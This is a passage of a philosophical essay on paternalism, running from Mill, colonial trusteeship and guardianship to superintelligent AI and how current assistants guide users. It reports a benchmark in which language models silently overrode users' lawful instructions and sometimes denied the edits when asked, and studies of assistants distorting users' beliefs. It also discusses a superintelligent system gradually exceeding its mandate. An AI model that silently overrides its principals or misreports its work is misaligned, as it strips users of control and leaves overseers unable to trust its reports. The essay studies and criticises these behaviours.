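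Whoever can overrule the guide may in turn dominate the person being guided. Pettit would divide this power so widely that no group can use it against another. Critics reply that citizens who can jointly restrain a ruler can also join forces against a neighbour. Pettit thinks that only complaints against the government could win the general support the people as a whole would need. That seems optimistic, since large majorities have often agreed to persecute a small minority. But organising a majority is still harder than changing one guide's mind.

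### Peoples said to be unready

Pettit's ideal applies to a society's "able-minded" adults, so a ruler can evade it by denying that the people he rules are fit to govern themselves. Colonial governments did this for generations, and *On Liberty* contains one of the best-known defences of the practice.

Mill excludes children and what he calls backward societies from his principle of liberty. He writes that despotism is legitimate "in dealing with barbarians, provided the end be their improvement", and provided that it actually improves them. The exclusion ends once people can be guided to their own improvement by "conviction or persuasion". Mill's *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations* adds that the only right such peoples have as nations is to treatment that will prepare them to become nations as early as possible.

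Mill describes a form of rule meant to build people's capacities, with a test of success and a point at which it should end. But he names no one except the ruler to judge whether it has succeeded or should end, and rulers had reasons to keep ruling. Mill himself worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

The factual premise was also false. The adults of colonised countries reasoned with one another, traded, argued about religion and changed their minds, as people do everywhere. Mill might have discovered the mistake by applying his own chapter on free discussion, where he argues that we are justified in acting on an opinion only if others have complete liberty to contradict and disprove it. A despot who punishes his critics denies them that liberty, so he has no good grounds for believing that his subjects are not ready for free discussion.

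After the First World War, the victors placed former German and Ottoman territories under mandates. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes their inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and says "advanced nations" should act as their tutors.

Unlike Mill's despot, these trustees had to answer to the League. Each sent it an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But the commission did not inspect the territories itself, and inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The commission was in much the same position as an accountant who reviews Tom's case from the guide's own files.

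Trustees could also gain by ending their guidance early. Britain assured the League that Iraq was ready for independence. Some members of the League's mandates commission feared for Iraq's minorities, but Iraq became independent in 1932. Britain had already made a treaty that let it keep air bases there. In 1933, Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian villagers. A judge with a stake in the decision may therefore end guidance too soon as well as too late.

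In December 1960, the UN General Assembly changed the rule when it adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. Forty-three African and Asian states sponsored the resolution, which passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. Its third paragraph says that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The fifth calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, according to their freely expressed will.

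Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain during the debate that colonial rule was a necessary transitional phase. They argued that each territory had its own circumstances, and that the test was what would best serve its people's interests. Australia gave the example of eastern New Guinea, which it governed, saying that physical difficulties had slowed progress there. Britain pointed out that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, and said these people needed to think carefully about their future.

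The Assembly decided that even where territories lacked money or trained officials, governments could not use this as a reason for delay, just as an election official may not discard a ballot because the voter is ignorant. Under the mandates, the trustee had supplied most of the evidence about whether a people could govern themselves. The new rule instead made the decision depend on what the people said they wanted. The United States argued that a people might choose something other than independence, and that Puerto Ricans had freely chosen to remain associated with the United States.

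The trustees were no longer accepted as judges of readiness, but they kept much of their control over timing. The Soviet Union proposed that all colonies become independent by the end of 1961, and the Assembly rejected this by 47 votes to 29, with 22 abstentions. A second Soviet amendment, to consider progress at the next session, won a majority but not the necessary two-thirds. In 1961 the Assembly set up a committee to monitor how the declaration was carried out. Eastern New Guinea became independent in 1975 as part of Papua New Guinea.

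A trustee that controls training can cause the unreadiness it then cites to justify its rule, just as Tom's guide can keep him incompetent by never letting him practise. If unreadiness prolongs that rule, the trustee gains from failing to prepare people. Defenders of a slower pace could point to the Congo, which was in chaos during the debate. Its soldiers had mutinied within days of independence from Belgium that June, but the army had no Congolese officers because Belgium had not promoted any. Resolution 1514 removed the incentive to leave people unprepared, though it could not protect the Congolese from the consequences of Belgium's neglect.

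The rule suited colonies because every colony had plenty of adults who could govern, even if they still needed training. It would be absurd for three-year-olds, who cannot look after themselves.

### Getting rights back after guardianship

Adults under guardianship are a harder case. A court has found, often correctly, that they cannot make certain decisions, and has given someone else authority over their money, their care or both. Some American states call this a conservatorship. Some people recover from a brain injury or a psychotic illness, and others learn to manage with support, so somebody has to decide when the guardian's authority should end.

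In many American states, a person under guardianship has to ask the court for her rights back and show that she has recovered. Under the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017), a model law that states may adopt, she needs only enough evidence to make a plausible case, and the court must then end the guardianship unless someone proves that she still needs it. The law in England and Wales goes further in one respect. A deputy, the nearest equivalent of a guardian, may not make a decision for someone if the deputy has reason to believe that she can make it herself. The court should also keep a deputy's powers as limited in scope and duration as practical.

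A judge deciding whether to end a guardianship usually relies on a clinician's assessment, testimony from people who know the person, and the impression she makes in court. The guardian may oppose her request and may control the money she needs for a lawyer or an assessment. Her record is also hard to interpret. If her rent has been paid on time for five years, she can say that she is managing well, and the guardian can say that the guardianship is working. As with the pupils who used AI tutors, how she does with help does not show how well she would do alone. A court could test this by first returning some decisions to her, such as control of a small account.

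The singer Britney Spears was under a conservatorship in California from 2008 to 2021. For much of that time she recorded albums and performed regularly in Las Vegas. In June 2021, she told the court that she had not known she could ask to end it. The judge ended the conservatorship that November without requiring a new psychological assessment. She had the right to contest it for 13 years, but that right was of little use to her while she did not know about it.

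A US Senate committee reported in 2018 that guardians were responsible for an estimated 1.3 million adults and about $50 billion of their assets. American courts have kept no reliable national count of how many of the people placed under guardianship regain their rights, but lawyers who work on these cases generally describe restoration as rare.

Even a reliable restoration rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate might be right, because many people under guardianship have dementia and will not recover, or it might mean that people who could manage never get a hearing. To tell the difference, courts could have independent assessors examine a random sample of people under guardianship, including those who have not complained, and count how many no longer need it.

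### A guide that nobody can overrule

Governments can force out a trustee, and courts can dismiss a guardian. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers an AI so much more intelligent than human beings that nobody could do either. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
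2. Something dominates us if it can interfere in our choices and we have no reliable control over whether it does.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in this way, however friendly it was.
4. So we should not want even a friendly one to exist.

Sparrow considers several replies. One is that the AI would interfere only for our good, but then it would be a benevolent dictator. Another is that it would consult us and do as we asked. Sparrow answers that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can ultimately overthrow it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. A third is that its designers could make it unable to want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that they could, and also wonders whether such a machine would still be a genuine agent. Luck answers this last doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child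 for fun, yet are still agents.

Luck's main reply is that nobody could overrule God either, so if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist, however good God would be. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise, and Luck rejects the idea that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity, helped by a friendly AI, grows decadent and fearful and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might become a rival. People then destroy or enslave all other sentient life unless the AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. The future in which it stops them is better, so Luck concludes that we should want only as much freedom as leaves something able to stop us for the right reasons.

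He compares this with parenthood. Anca Gheaus argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children to give them intimacy and adequate care, but should still dominate them as little as possible.

Luck's example is a good objection to the view that freedom should never give way to anything, but it gives no reason to let an AI override people for their own good. The AI in the example protects aliens from human beings, and Mill also allowed force to prevent harm to others. Parents do override their children for the children's own good, but children grow up, and Luck does not claim that adults are like children in this respect. The comparison with God also obscures the practical problem of finding out whether an AI is good. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, but people could be wrong about an AI and would then be unable to remove it. Luck is not confident that a friendly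 AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

As with the God Machine, people might not know they were being restrained. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold call such a future "a well-curated moral zoo" and ask whether we want it.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks designers might reduce the danger by making such a system humble, cautious and multilateral. A professor who teaches Kant can out-argue a student and still accept that the student may be right about a passage. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert colleague who disagrees, and an AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. A cautious AI would take a small step, see how people react and then reconsider. A multilateral AI would seek approval from humans, and from other AI systems with different designs or goals, before acting.

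Schwitzgebel's case for caution applies even to an AI with good values. If every agent brings about whatever it calculates to be best, and an outcome takes only one agent to produce, one agent can impose that outcome even if 99% of the others think it is worse. Even superintelligent systems would have a reason to go slowly, because they would find it hard to predict one another. Each might have to reproduce all of another's reasoning to know what the other would do.

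Schwitzgebel also suggests that an AI might value human life as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave people alone. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that nature lovers also manage wildlife, and that such an AI might manage people without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

Humility and caution would make a superintelligent guide much safer, but they would not answer Sparrow's objection, because the guide would still be a master. Whether multilateralism would answer it depends on whether others can stop the AI by refusing approval. If the AI asks for approval but could go ahead without it, people still depend on the AI choosing to respect a refusal. If other systems could stop it, its power would no longer be unchecked, but people would then depend on those systems to disagree with it when they should, and not to join it in ruling them.

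### Checks across a very large gap

Rost considers whether people could give a superintelligent system a limited public office. In this arrangement, a constitution confines the system to a stated task, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every power they have not delegated, and can suspend, replace or dissolve the system. Its authority must also be renewed regularly. Rost uses the arrangement to test what political theory requires of anyone who governs, but does not recommend it.

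The system has most of the checks Tom could want, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. But Rost finds that it fails four of six tests because of the gap in ability rather than careless design. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. Several systems could check one another, so one breakdown would not be catastrophic, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's task. The other two failures seem to need new theory, because nobody has explained how people could accept reasons they cannot follow, or contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything.

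The Roman Republic had a similar office. In an emergency, it could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. But a dictator knew only a little more than other Romans, who could see when the emergency was over and punish him if he stayed on.

A superintelligent official might never need to break its limits to gain more authority. Rost describes how legislators who saw it do well at one task could lawfully give it another. In a crisis, it might act beyond its mandate, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries between tasks are also vague. Each extension could be reasonable, but each would leave people with less practice at governing and less able to judge whether to renew the system's authority.

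Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes an even larger gap, in a thought experiment where humans serve ants. If the humans do only what ants can ask for, they build bridges and spear anteaters but can do nothing about disease. Giving only advice would not help, because they cannot explain infection to an ant. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug. In another version, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not complain, because they could not understand what an anteater farm is.

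The humans might instead try to work out what the ants would want if they understood more. Conitzer imagines a council that decides, after much controversy, that some ants should travel in spaceships at nearly the speed of light. The ants have no opinion about this, and there is probably no fact about what they would want. If the gap between people and an AI were small enough that people could follow an issue with long study and help, they could still usefully take part in decisions. Conitzer thinks it would be hard to be confident that the gap will stay that small.

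These examples suggest that the usual checks depend on two different things, what people can judge and what someone can make the guide do.

| Check | What people must be able to judge | What must happen even if the guide objects |
|---|---|---|
| Contestation | Whether a decision wronged them | Someone reverses the decision |
| Independent review | Whether the guide has done well | The reviewer gets evidence and orders changes |
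| Burden of proof on the guide | Whether its proof is sound | Guidance ends if the proof fails |
| Fixed time limit | Whether the date has come | Guidance ends on that date |
| Exit | Whether they want to leave | They leave and can live without the guide |

Contestation and review are weakened most when the guide is far more capable than the people it guides, because they require those people to assess its decisions. Putting the burden of proof on the guide helps if people refuse to accept any proof they cannot follow. They would then sometimes reject guidance that was good for them, and a persuasive guide might still convince them with a bad argument. A time limit or a right to leave requires much less understanding. But if people can renew the guide's authority, they still have to judge its performance, and if they have come to depend on it, they may not dare to leave.

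Checks also hold up better if they depend on a plain fact rather than on the quality of a decision. Ruth's surgeon knows more about infected feet than she or any judge does, but a court can still punish the surgeon for operating without her consent, because the judge needs to know only that she was competent and said no. Resolution 1514 similarly replaced the trustee's opinion about readiness with the people's own wishes.

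But the court can protect Ruth only because it has power over the surgeon. No rule would restrain a guide that could ignore the court or persuade the judge that Ruth had said yes. People who want to be able to end a superintelligent guide's authority would have to keep the means of doing so out of its control from the beginning, since they could hardly take them back later.

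## How AI assistants guide and correct their users

A user who dislikes the advice of today's AI assistants can close the window or try a competitor, and the company can retrain the assistant. But one assistant may advise millions of people, so a habit that would affect only a single doctor's patients can affect as many people as a public policy. AI companies therefore write documents describing how they want their assistants to treat people, and two of these deal directly with paternalism.

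### Two rulebooks

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because a rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

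OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises the new text, which now calls the model "GPT". Earlier additions on reliance and mental health appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

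Between them, the two companies use nearly all the principles philosophers have proposed for a guide, and each passage leaves something for the model to judge.

| Subject | What the model should do | Principle | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Claude) | Voice concerns, then do the task the user's way | Never override | Which matters are the user's own |
| Wellbeing (Claude) | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Maximise welfare, within limits | How much weight, and when concern becomes paternalistic |
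| Reflection (GPT) | Mention what might change the user's mind | Idealised wishes, as a reason for advice only | Which regrets are likely enough to mention |
| Human agency (GPT) | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Build capacity | Whether this user wants to learn |
| Delusions and mania (GPT) | Acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false ideas | Treat defective choices differently | Whether an odd belief is a symptom |
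| Oversight (both) | Let authorised people stop and correct the model | Keep the guide accountable | Who is properly authorised |

The companies mean different things by autonomy. Askell and colleagues treat it as a right to decide about things within one's "own life and purview". If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to fix it her way. OpenAI's new value of human agency concerns an ability. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant a tool and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The newer wording is closer to the capacity-building rule, but it only states a purpose for GPT's help and does not permit GPT to override anyone. It is also a default, so a user who wants her tax return done without a lesson can say so.

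Claude's constitution describes a conflict between autonomy and wellbeing but doesn't define its terms. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In their example, a user says that his boss will fire him if he can't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Under Dworkin's definition, a kind remark about stress isn't paternalistic because it doesn't interfere with anything. Under Shiffrin's wider definition, the remark might be paternalistic if Claude makes it because it thinks it knows better than the user what he should attend to, so a model that avoided paternalism in this sense would say much less.

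OpenAI is more explicit about how an assistant may use its predictions about a user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. This limit is very close to Enoch's view that hypothetical consent cannot protect a person's sovereignty. It is also stricter than Ben-Moshe's internal paternalism, under which doctors could delay Mr. R.'s death while they talked it over with him.

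Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone would object to one reminder. A harder case is a user who has ignored two reminders and wants to send an email that will clearly get her fired. The quoted passage implies that GPT should help her send it.

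### Limits that users cannot remove

Some of OpenAI's rules apply whatever the user wants. OpenAI says that in October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so no user or developer can override it. A lonely man could not waive the rule even if he said, calmly and after long thought, that he preferred the assistant's company to other people's.

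That looks like hard paternalism. OpenAI could reply that it is only declining to supply something, as Rob does when he hides his own car keys from Fatima. A better defence is that months of affectionate conversation with the assistant may have produced the man's preference for it, in which case a guide should not rely on his approval. But this defence requires some evidence about how his preference formed, and the rule applies to everyone.

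In December 2025, OpenAI added principles that give users aged 13 to 17 more protection. Under these principles, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities with them and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. Godwin's objection applies here too, because a well-informed seventeen-year-old may understand a risk better than an adult who gets the help. Unlike Godwin's doctor, an assistant usually can't examine the person, which gives it a practical reason to use age, but it may not know the person's age either.

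In both documents, AI assistants are accountable mainly to the companies. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine the people authorised to check AI systems, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They add that this does not mean doing whatever individual users say. So if Claude treats a user paternalistically, the oversight rule lets Anthropic correct Claude but gives the user no power to make Anthropic do so, and the user's main protection is being able to leave.

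### A winter walk

Suppose Nadia, an adult, asks an assistant to plan a four-day January walk across the Cairngorms, a mountain range in Scotland. She wants to go alone and leave her phone at home. The plan is legal, and the danger is mostly to her. The assistant could refuse, help after warning her, or help without comment.

Someone who wants to maximise welfare would defend refusing if it saved lives, which depends on what people do after being refused. In an invented example, a thousand people ask for such a plan. A good plan leaves each of them with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and a poor plan doubles the risk. If the assistant helps them all, about one will die. If it refuses and 900 go anyway with poor plans, the expected number of deaths is 1.8. On these numbers, refusing saves lives only if more than half give up the idea, and the assistant rarely finds out how many do. This is one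 reason to agree with Askell and colleagues that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

A soft paternalist has reason to hold back only if Nadia's choice might not be voluntary and informed, as it might not be if she had added that nobody would miss her or seemed to think there would be no snow. Unlike Feinberg's policeman, who had to use force first, the assistant can ask her.

Warning and then helping resembles Mill's label on a bottle of poison, and it fits Anthropic's example of the bug and OpenAI's passage on reflection. The assistant might tell Nadia that she will have only about seven hours of daylight, and that without a phone she could not call for help if she broke an ankle. If she wanted to learn, it could show her how to read an avalanche forecast, which would also help her on later walks. Part of the warning would not be paternalistic, because it would concern the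 volunteers who would have to go out and look for her.

Helping without comment is easiest to defend if Nadia says she has led winter expeditions for twenty years. A warning would then tell her nothing new, and Quong could say that it expresses a low opinion of her ability to run her own life. A competent plan would still include the hours of daylight and the avalanche forecast. The difference between helping and warning depends largely on whether the assistant presents these facts as part of the route or as reasons to stay at home.

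When an assistant knows nothing about a user, the best default seems to be a short warning followed by full help. An expert can read the warning in a few seconds, and it might save a beginner's life. Once Nadia has shown she understands the danger, more warnings would give her no new information and would only pressure her.

A worse response than any of these would be for the assistant to quietly move the route into the valleys and let Nadia believe it was the plan she had asked for. She would lose the walk she chose without knowing that the assistant had overruled her, and she might set out with the wrong map.

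### Silent changes to people's work

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested how often language models override their users' business instructions. He gave 15 models the same 145 lawful, clear instructions, such as to draft payment terms the user had already negotiated, write a personnel policy or update software. A model passed if it wrote what the user had requested or clearly separated its suggested changes from the draft. It failed if it weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning the change.

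| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The two Claude models together failed on 66.7% of one group of personnel tasks, compared with 5.1% for the other 13 models. They also failed on 70.8% of legal tasks, compared with 19.9% for the other models.

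These results are hard to reconcile with the behaviour Askell and colleagues describe. In their example, Claude tells a programmer its objection and makes the fix she asked for, whereas many of AlShikh's prompts produced neither an objection nor the requested work. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. One possible explanation is that a model trained to care about everyone's interests and to use its judgment will sometimes act on that judgment without saying so. AlShikh's results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, since the models differ in many other ways.

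Some of the changes may not have been paternalistic. A model that softens a harsh personnel policy may be protecting the employees from the manager, whereas one that adds a safety clause to protect the manager from a lawsuit is acting for the manager's own good. In both cases, failing to tell the manager about the change is a separate wrong, because she can't argue with a change she doesn't know about and may sign a contract that differs from the one she negotiated.

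AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of their overrides, over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of these cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, because a model under pressure may agree with a false accusation. The denials are more worrying because they suggest that asking an assistant what it did is not a reliable way to check it.

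### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Researchers can fairly easily spot when an assistant overrides business instructions by comparing the draft with the request. It is harder to tell whether an assistant has damaged someone's judgment about her own life. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors were affiliated with the University of Toronto.

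They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, which she had cared about more. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, because she is short of time, let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her position.

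Unlike the capacity-building rule, this definition concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, regardless of what happens to her abilities. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if she needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation is not disempowered by losing the ability to steer by the stars.

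The definition also leaves out domination. Sharma and colleagues write that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. Pettit would reply that the prisoner is still not free. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a guide with unchecked power over someone could get a perfect score as long as it was truthful and did not interfere with her values. The researchers chose the narrower concept partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which also prevented them from following one person's growing dependence over months.

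A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what she does next, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An automated system rated each conversation for whether it could distort the user's beliefs, and whether she was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. Distorted belief was the most common severe problem, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Potential disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

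The researchers also had their system summarise groups of similar conversations without showing them any user's words. In one group, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. The assistant supplied the wording and emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. In another, people addressed the assistant as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Elsewhere, the assistant called users' partners or relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic", or answered stories of persecution with "CONFIRMED".

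Not all of these people were necessarily worse off. Someone who asks for help with a love letter may just want a better letter, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to another's judgment need not be disempowering. But the study found some people who later regretted messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant endorsed and acted on them. These cases are better evidence of harm than the ratings of potential, but they can't show how common such harm is, because most people never report back what happened.

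### Approval at the time

Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment.

A thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer helped the user, because she gives it before acting on the advice, for example by sending a message or leaving a partner. If the assistant has just persuaded her that her colleagues are plotting against her, that new belief also affects her rating, as it does for Bob after the conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' model. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But high ratings do not show that the exchanges were harmful. The researchers themselves suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer.

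The ratings matter because companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. They often use a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would choose, to reward the assistant for giving that kind of answer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the qualities Anthropic's kind of training aims for. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for disempowerment higher.

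In the feedback data, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues draw no conclusion about its cause. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Who defines flourishing

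If approval is a poor guide to people's good, a company might want its assistant to aim at that good more directly. *Positive Alignment*, the 2026 paper on AI systems that support human flourishing, takes up this possibility. A case for such systems can be put together from the evidence about ratings:

1. An assistant that advises people every day affects how their lives go, whatever its makers intend.
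2. Rules against serious harm leave most of its advice open.
3. If users' immediate approval settles the rest, the assistant will tend to give people what pleases them, even when it distorts their judgment.
4. So its makers should also give it some concern for how people's lives go in the longer run.

The argument is persuasive within its scope, but its third premise depends on how much weight approval has in training. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much of this concern belongs in an assistant's character. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October revision removed or cut back instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, as part of retiring its guidance on style. He thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity is not a matter of style. He contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

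The main objection is that a company may lack the standing to define flourishing for its users. If it tells its assistant to promote flourishing, it has to give the assistant some idea of what flourishing is, and that idea will then be applied to people who disagree about how to live. The company also has a commercial interest in how it defines flourishing. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. They say they want Claude to have genuine care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. But people also disagree about what is wise, and Anthropic decides which answers to reward in training.

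Sharma and colleagues try to avoid the problem by leaving values to the user. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI risks disempowering them if it replaces their value judgments with its own, however good its intentions. This view of the good is much more modest than most, but it is not neutral. A devout woman who believes that her values come from scripture, and that her feelings about them are a temptation, would not want an assistant that kept asking her to consult her feelings.

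Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec. That may improve the document, but people who answer can't make the company change anything. By Pettit's standard, they would have a real check only if somebody independent could reverse OpenAI's decision.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the assistant does with its idea of flourishing. If it asks Nadia once whether anyone knows her route, she can ignore the question, so it hardly matters whose values prompted it. If it refuses to plan the walk because it considers solitude bad for people, the company has imposed its view of a good life on her. The objection is more serious still when she cannot see the influence, such as when the assistant changes her route without telling her.

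The most promising arrangement would let users say what they want help with in the longer term, and change their answer whenever they like. Someone who wants to write her own love letters could tell the assistant to give her comments but no drafts. Because she set that standard herself, the assistant could remind her of it without claiming to know better. The arrangement works less well for people who don't know what they want and ask the assistant to help them decide. What they say a good life is may then come largely from the company that makes the assistant, whose influence the arrangement was meant to limit.
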